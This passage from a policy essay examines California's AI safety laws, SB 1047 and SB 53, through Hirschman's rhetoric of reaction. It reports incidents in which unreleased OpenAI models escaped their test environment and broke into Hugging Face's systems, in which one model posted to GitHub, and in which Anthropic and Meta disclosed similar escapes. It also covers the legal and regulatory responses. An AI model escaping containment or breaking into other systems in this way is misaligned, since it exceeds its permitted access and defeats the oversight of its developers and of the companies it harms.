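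The law did not cover the incident because legislators had defined reportable events by the harm done, and this one hurt nobody physically. Newsom's objection to compute thresholds does not explain the gap, since the models were among the most powerful in the world and OpenAI was well above the revenue threshold. A law based on how people use AI, as Newsom had suggested in 2024, might not have covered the incident either, because no customer was using the models.

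Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and its reporting requirement probably would have. The bill would have required developers to report a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls around it, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's systems seems to meet it.

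It is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. The bill allowed developers to test dangerous models internally, since nobody can assess a model without testing it. But one of the auditors the bill required might have noticed that the test environment was weak. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors and is now at the advocacy group Encode, thinks mandatory audits would have helped.

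An auditor with legal powers might have added to the investigation that did take place. OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to report on whether the company had complied with the law.

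Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, by extending it to models still in training or testing. As Constantin describes the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would leave out much else. The same week that OpenAI acknowledged the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. If that model did not break into anything, the proposed rule would not apply, even though the escape was the same kind of warning. OpenAI would also benefit if the legislature adopted OpenAI's wording before anyone proposed something broader. Still,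 the request would add to OpenAI's duties, and no other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law.

### How officials responded

If SB 53 had falsely reassured California's officials, we would expect them to cite the law and do nothing more. A spokesperson for Newsom came close to this. When Mission Local asked about the veto in September, the spokesperson replied that the question ignored Newsom's signing of SB 53, a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom's office could not have given that answer if he had signed no AI safety law.

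But Newsom's government was also acting. In August Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and in late September served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That same month Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

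In November his administration published the results. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, including small ones;
- companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- they would have to report more kinds of incident;
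- the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- it could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

These proposals go beyond SB 1047, which gave no official the power to order an immediate shutdown and did not apply to small companies. They are not law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to enact them.

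Without waiting for new legislation, Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, asking the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the company "misled the public". The complaint alleges that OpenAI had promised strict control and constant oversight of such tests while missing or ignoring signs that its models had escaped. If the allegation is true, the public's false reassurance about these tests came from OpenAI rather than from the law.

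On this evidence, SB 53 was insufficient but did not backfire. Without it, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident to the state's emergency office, and prosecutors kept every legal tool they already had. But all these steps followed a public scandal, so it is harder to know whether SB 53 had made officials less watchful in the quiet months before July, when complacency would have done its harm. A survey of legislators in the spring of 2026 might have shown whether it had.

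Officials learned from the incident mainly because Hugging Face announced the breach and OpenAI chose to explain it; SB 53 contributed little. KQED points out that nobody knows how often models have escaped at companies that kept quiet. Singer and colleagues now say California has to strengthen incident reporting, among other things. The failure also complicates Bailey's case for transparency over prescriptive rules, because a transparency law still has to prescribe what companies must report, and SB 53's definition proved too narrow within seven months.

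### Does a modest law block a stronger one?

A law can also do harm by taking the place of a better one, which is the argument from distraction that Sunstein described. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up California's AI policy by about two years. That estimate describes the effect of the veto. Judging whether SB 53 added to the delay requires looking at what legislators did after SB 53 became law.

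| Date | What happened | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Would weaken or remove it |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Similar |
| By June 2026 | Illinois legislators pass SB 315 | Stronger, because it makes outside audits mandatory |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress circulate a draft federal bill | Similar, with outside audits added |
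| September 2026 | California has passed SB 813 and AB 1405 | Adds a framework for independent checks |
| November 2026 | Newsom's administration makes its proposals | Much stronger |

New York provides the best evidence that a weaker law can block a stronger one. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Hochul's changes came afterwards, when opponents of the original text could point to SB 53 as a weaker standard. But SB 53 may not have made much difference, because industry lobbying could have weakened the RAISE Act anyway. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation and met fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry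 lobbying.

Illinois is the best evidence on the other side. Its legislators borrowed the structure of the California law and made audits compulsory. They did this before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain their decision. Other alarming news might, such as Anthropic's decision in April to restrict the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. But the legislators already had California's law to copy and only needed to add to it.

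California's own changes are harder to interpret. SB 813 dates from 2025, so its sponsor was already working on independent verification before Newsom signed SB 53, and the November proposals came after the attack. Events also revived interest in a kill switch. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that support for the idea had faded and that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included a kill switch. Five months later, Newsom's administration wanted the power to order a shutdown. SB 53 did not prevent this change and is unlikely to have caused it.

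Albergotti (2026), who is sceptical of the whole sequence of laws, argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws like California's new verification law become outdated almost immediately. SB 53's reporting rule supports his argument. Yet a legislature that has already passed one law can make the next revision more quickly, because it has a text to amend, a committee that understands it and an office that receives the reports.

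California's rules could also backfire by leading the federal government to forbid all state regulation of AI, which might leave the public with less protection than if the state had done nothing. Trump's December 2025 order looks like a step in that direction. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state rules.

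That campaign began before SB 53 became law. Congress had already debated and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the administration had published a plan to discourage such laws in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the bill. States had introduced hundreds of AI bills, on many subjects besides frontier models. The order did not end state legislation, as Illinois showed. By June 2026 the administration, alarmed by Mythos, had itself set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release.

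A federal law could still prevent states from going beyond a modest standard. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and bar states from adopting stricter rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress had agreed that month, California might have lost the power to adopt most of what its governor proposed in November.

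Much would depend on what the federal law required. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft Great American AI Act closely follows the state laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the bill would create a system of independent audits and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to help run it. The bill would protect Californians better than SB 53 does now, but if it also overrode state laws, California could no longer fix later gaps in protection with laws of its own.

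## Does fitting Hirschman's pattern count against an argument?

An argument that fits Hirschman's pattern deserves closer scrutiny, but it may still be right. Opponents of reform have used the perversity, futility and jeopardy theses against so many different measures that hearing one again is little evidence against a new measure. Hirschman accepted that this doesn't refute the arguments, and he found that reformers also have stock arguments, some of which supporters of SB 1047 used.

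### Why repetition looks suspicious

Hirschman wanted his history of arguments against reform to establish "some presumption", as Sunstein quotes him, that the standard reactionary reasoning is "frequently faulty", because critics invoke it "almost routinely" in very different situations. Poor relief in the 1830s, votes for working men and compulsory seat belts have hardly anything in common. If critics of all three predict that each measure will backfire, some of them are probably repeating a familiar conclusion without studying the case.

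Hirschman also suspected that critics liked the perversity thesis for reasons unconnected with its truth. Someone who announces that a reform will backfire looks shrewder than the reformers, and he asked whether critics embraced the idea "for the express purpose of feeling good about themselves". Sunstein adds a finding from psychology, desirability bias, people's tendency to believe what they would like to be true. An investor who stands to lose money from a safety law would be relieved to hear that the law is dangerous, and may not check the reasoning carefully.

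Repetition can also sway officials who cannot judge a prediction for themselves. In KQED's report on the SB 1047 veto, *California Blinks* (2024), the political scientist Thad Kousser says that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects. He suggests that a veto may have seemed safer with "so many industry voices" calling the bill dangerous. Kousser was speculating, but if he was right, the number of people making the prediction partly substituted for evidence.

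A prediction that a reform will backfire is weak evidence when critics make it routinely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 reforms backfire, and that critics predict it for 45 of those 50 and for 570 of the other 950. Only 45 of their 615 predictions are right, or about 7 percent. A listener who started with a 5 percent chance that a reform would backfire should therefore raise it only to about 7 percent on hearing them. If the critics still predicted those 45 backfires but raised only 48 false alarms, they would be right nearly half the time.

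Even indiscriminate critics' predictions slightly raise the probability that a reform will backfire in this example. They never lower it, so fitting Hirschman's pattern is no evidence that a reform is safe. The probability is low mostly because the example assumes that few reforms backfire, and Hirschman never counted how many do. The calculation also leaves out any reasons the critics give, which a listener could check.

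### Hirschman's critics and his reply

The historian Jerry Muller attacked the book within months, in an article titled "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination". Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist who had written a book on perverse effects, criticised it in the journal *Le Débat* in 1992. Hirschman replied in the same issue, with a title describing the intransigent argument as an *idée reçue*, a notion people accept because everyone repeats it. He reused part of this reply in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993).

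Hirschman also conceded his critics' main point. He wrote that showing that opponents had used one of the three arguments he described against a reform "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation" of what they said. The libertarian David Gordon quotes this line in *Tea for One* (1996), a hostile review in the Mises Review, and is amazed that such an eminent scholar needed critics to point it out.

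Gordon also argues that Hirschman's scheme covers almost every objection, because anyone who accepts a proposal's aims can hardly oppose it except by claiming that it will fail to achieve them. That is an overstatement, since someone who makes a jeopardy claim can accept that the measure will work and object to the damage it does elsewhere. Some objections to SB 1047, such as the complaint that Congress should act instead, fit none of the three theses. But most of the objections in opponents' letters did fit, and because these ranged from careful readings of the text to plain mistakes, the pattern can't be used to tell good objections from bad ones.

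Critics on Hirschman's list have sometimes been right. Dunn points out that Burke's warnings about the French Revolution proved correct in the short term. He thinks the three theses are easy to misapply but may also carry urgent warnings. He says the best way to defeat such an argument is to show that its reasoning is fallacious or that it does not apply to the case, either of which requires examining the case.

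The word "reactionary" doesn't help answer this question. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Shorten, 2015) argues that Hirschman's theory needs a better definition of reaction. The word is a poor fit for SB 1047's opponents, who included senior Democrats and advocates of open-source software.

In The American Prospect, Hirschman later advised reformers to learn the three theses and take them seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also advised them to stop looking for perverse effects once the search takes more effort than it is likely to be worth, since they will never foresee every problem or every remedy that people may devise later.

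In Wiener's case, SB 1047's opponents did much of this searching. He told KQED that he had met the bill's most vocal critics, including Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism. Some objections led to improvements, such as removing the provision for certifying a model's safety before the model existed.

### What a speaker's motive can tell us

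Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who defended SB 1047, told KQED that Newsom vetoed it because the largest technology companies have become so rich and powerful that few politicians will confront them. He may be right, but Newsom's motive doesn't show whether the bill would have backfired.

Sunstein warns against judging a reform by whether companies support it. Chater and Loewenstein had treated corporate support for nudges as a clue that nudges don't work. Sunstein replied that a company acting out of self-interest may still support a good reform and oppose a bad one. He also noted that companies have fought some nudges, including graphic warnings on tobacco.

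A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders cannot see a company's plans, so when it says that it will leave California, they should allow for its interest in making the threat. But anyone can check a company's claim that a clause in the bill applies to open models by reading the clause. a16z had the same financial interest when it misread the bill's thresholds as when it rightly questioned the wording of the shutdown rule, so its investments do not explain either one.

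### Stock arguments for reform

Hirschman matched each of the three theses with a progressive counterpart. Reformers answer the perversity thesis by saying that disaster will follow if they don't act, the futility thesis by saying that history is on their side, and the jeopardy thesis by saying that the new reform will strengthen earlier achievements. He thought reformers could drop the first argument most easily and the second almost as easily, and he advised them to use the third sparingly.

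**Imminent danger.** Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 covered harms that "people are trying to perpetrate today". He asked whether California would let large AI models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and said this was "not science fiction". Hirschman called the crude version of the imminent-danger argument "blackmail". He agreed with the economist Gunnar Myrdal that reformers should defend their policies as right and just, without invoking imaginary disasters.

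Supporters of a law against catastrophes can't follow that advice, because preventing disasters is the purpose of the law. And some warnings of disaster are correct. The conservative magazine Chronicles, in its review of Hirschman's book, gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

Wiener's warning should meet the same standard as his opponents' predictions. He could easily show that people attempt such attacks, but he also needed to show that the covered models would make the attacks easier and that the bill's duties would reduce this danger by a worthwhile amount. His remarks to KQED contain no estimate of either, so on their own they are as incomplete as the June coalition's sentence about safety research. But Hirschman complained about reformers who use a looming disaster to demand action whatever the consequences,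 and Wiener had spent months amending his bill to limit its side effects.

Supporters of a modest law can also make a backfire claim. They can argue that if companies block the law, a disaster will follow and legislators will respond with much stricter rules. Western reformers argued similarly after 1917, presenting their programmes as a way to avoid revolution.

Events in California seem to fit, though it is doubtful that the veto of SB 1047 backfired on the bill's opponents. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and four months later Newsom's administration proposed rules that went beyond the bill. The veto backfired on opponents only if it left them with stricter rules than they would have faced if Newsom had signed. But the break-in might have happened under SB 1047 too, and legislators could then have tightened the law. Newsom's proposals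 also aren't law yet. Moreover, the argument is meant for people who dislike regulation. A supporter of strict rules would be glad to see them, though not the disaster that brought them about.

Marcus made a related prediction. He told KQED that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" and probably nobody would make it fix the damage. If he was right, companies should have become less careful afterwards. Since then, the largest developers have published longer safety frameworks, but several have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Nobody knows what they would have done under SB 1047, so nobody can tell how much of this the veto caused.

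The mutual support argument holds that two aims help each other. SB 1047's title included the phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation", and Wiener called safety and innovation the bill's "dual goals". Hirschman's example of the argument is the claim that there is no need to choose between environmental protection and economic growth. He didn't want reformers to give up such claims altogether, since two aims sometimes do support each other. But he thought reformers who believe their proposal has no downsides are badly prepared for debate and may come to resent anything that stands in its way.

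Parts of SB 1047 could have served both safety and innovation. CalCompute might have helped startups and researchers if legislators had funded it. Other parts would have put the two in conflict, because an audit costs money and a ban on releasing a dangerous model delays a product even when it prevents harm. A supporter who said that safety and innovation go together had to explain which provisions would help innovation, and whether they would help it more than the audits and delays would hurt it.

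Some supporters were more candid. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote after the veto that the final bill "was not perfect" but was "a promising first step". Opponents may be alarmed precisely because it was a first step. Hirschman treated slippery-slope arguments, in which critics oppose an acceptable measure because of what might follow, as a form of the jeopardy thesis. Critics who argue this way also need to explain how the later steps would come about.

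In KQED's report, Kousser says Newsom was hoping to be on the right side of history after vetoing the bill. This fits Lozada's observation in *A good faith examination of bad faith* (2022) that opposing sides in American politics now both claim history's support and both warn that their opponents put everything in jeopardy. Claiming history's support does not show that a particular law will work.

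### Similar analysis in the AI debate

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, examined the debate's rhetoric in 2025 without citing Hirschman. It described a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that portrayed AI regulation as anti-innovation, and argued that the fight over SB 1047 had encouraged people to treat regulation and innovation as opposites. It also criticised the belief that AI's current course is inevitable. That belief resembles the progressive argument that history is on one's side, but here it helps the opponents of regulation.

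AI Now's evidence is about what people said and when they changed their minds. It points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. It also quotes eight Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy".

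This shows that the objection about innovation was common and that some of the people making it were inconsistent. It doesn't show that they were wrong about SB 1047, because AI Now didn't estimate how much the bill would have slowed innovation. Altman's reversal also has more than one possible explanation. AI Now attributes the industry's change of position to a shift of political power towards deregulation, but a company can support regulation in general and object to a particular bill. A shift towards deregulation doesn't explain why OpenAI asked California for a stricter law in August 2026, either.

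AI Now is too hard on Anthropic when it says the company "waffled" before offering hedged support for the bill. Hirschman asked reformers to hedge by admitting that a reform has costs and that its effects are hard to predict.

AI Now also uses a stock argument, which Sunstein calls the argument from distraction. It says that concern about existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity) has often drawn attention away from the harms that AI companies already cause and from enforcing existing laws. To support this, AI Now would need to identify laws or enforcement actions that failed because officials were busy with existential risk. California in 2024 is not a promising example, because Newsom signed 17 bills on specific problems with generative AI in the same year that legislators fought over SB 1047, according to KQED.

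Orange Pill Wiki's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* applies Hirschman's categories to AI. It classes the claim that restrictions threaten innovation and competitiveness as a jeopardy thesis, and finds the argument from imminent danger among people who fear an AI catastrophe. Both labels are reasonable. It also complains that the three theses discourage people from speaking up, because they imply that doing so will cause harm. They may well have that effect, but a discouraging warning can still be true.

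### How to use the pattern

When an argument fits the pattern, a listener should ask how the harm would come about and how large each step is likely to be. If the speaker has good answers, the argument's long history no longer matters. If not, the listener should neither assume the harm is likely nor dismiss it as imaginary.

The argument that SB 1047 would have weakened safety research by discouraging open models holds up fairly well. Developers could plausibly have withheld their models' weights to avoid liability for altered copies, which would have prevented some research. But the loss would have been small at first, because researchers were doing much of their work on models far below the bill's threshold. Their work with open models would also have had to be remarkably valuable for losing part of it to outweigh the bill's benefits. The drawback is real and would probably have grown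 with time, but the argument falls well short of showing that the bill would have backfired.

a16z's warning that criminals could exploit the shutdown mechanism does worse. It has the paradoxical appeal that Hirschman noticed in perversity claims, since a safety device becomes a weapon. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already switch them off, so the bill would have given an intruder little that was new. The intruder would also have had to turn the shutdown into one of the bill's critical harms. That might be possible if a power grid depended on the model and had no backup, but anyone making the argument would have to say how likely this was and compare it with the harm that a shutdown could prevent. a16z had a somewhat better case when it wrote its letter, before the August amendments settled that the duty did not reach downloaded copies. A remote switch built into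 every one of those would have been a new target for criminals.
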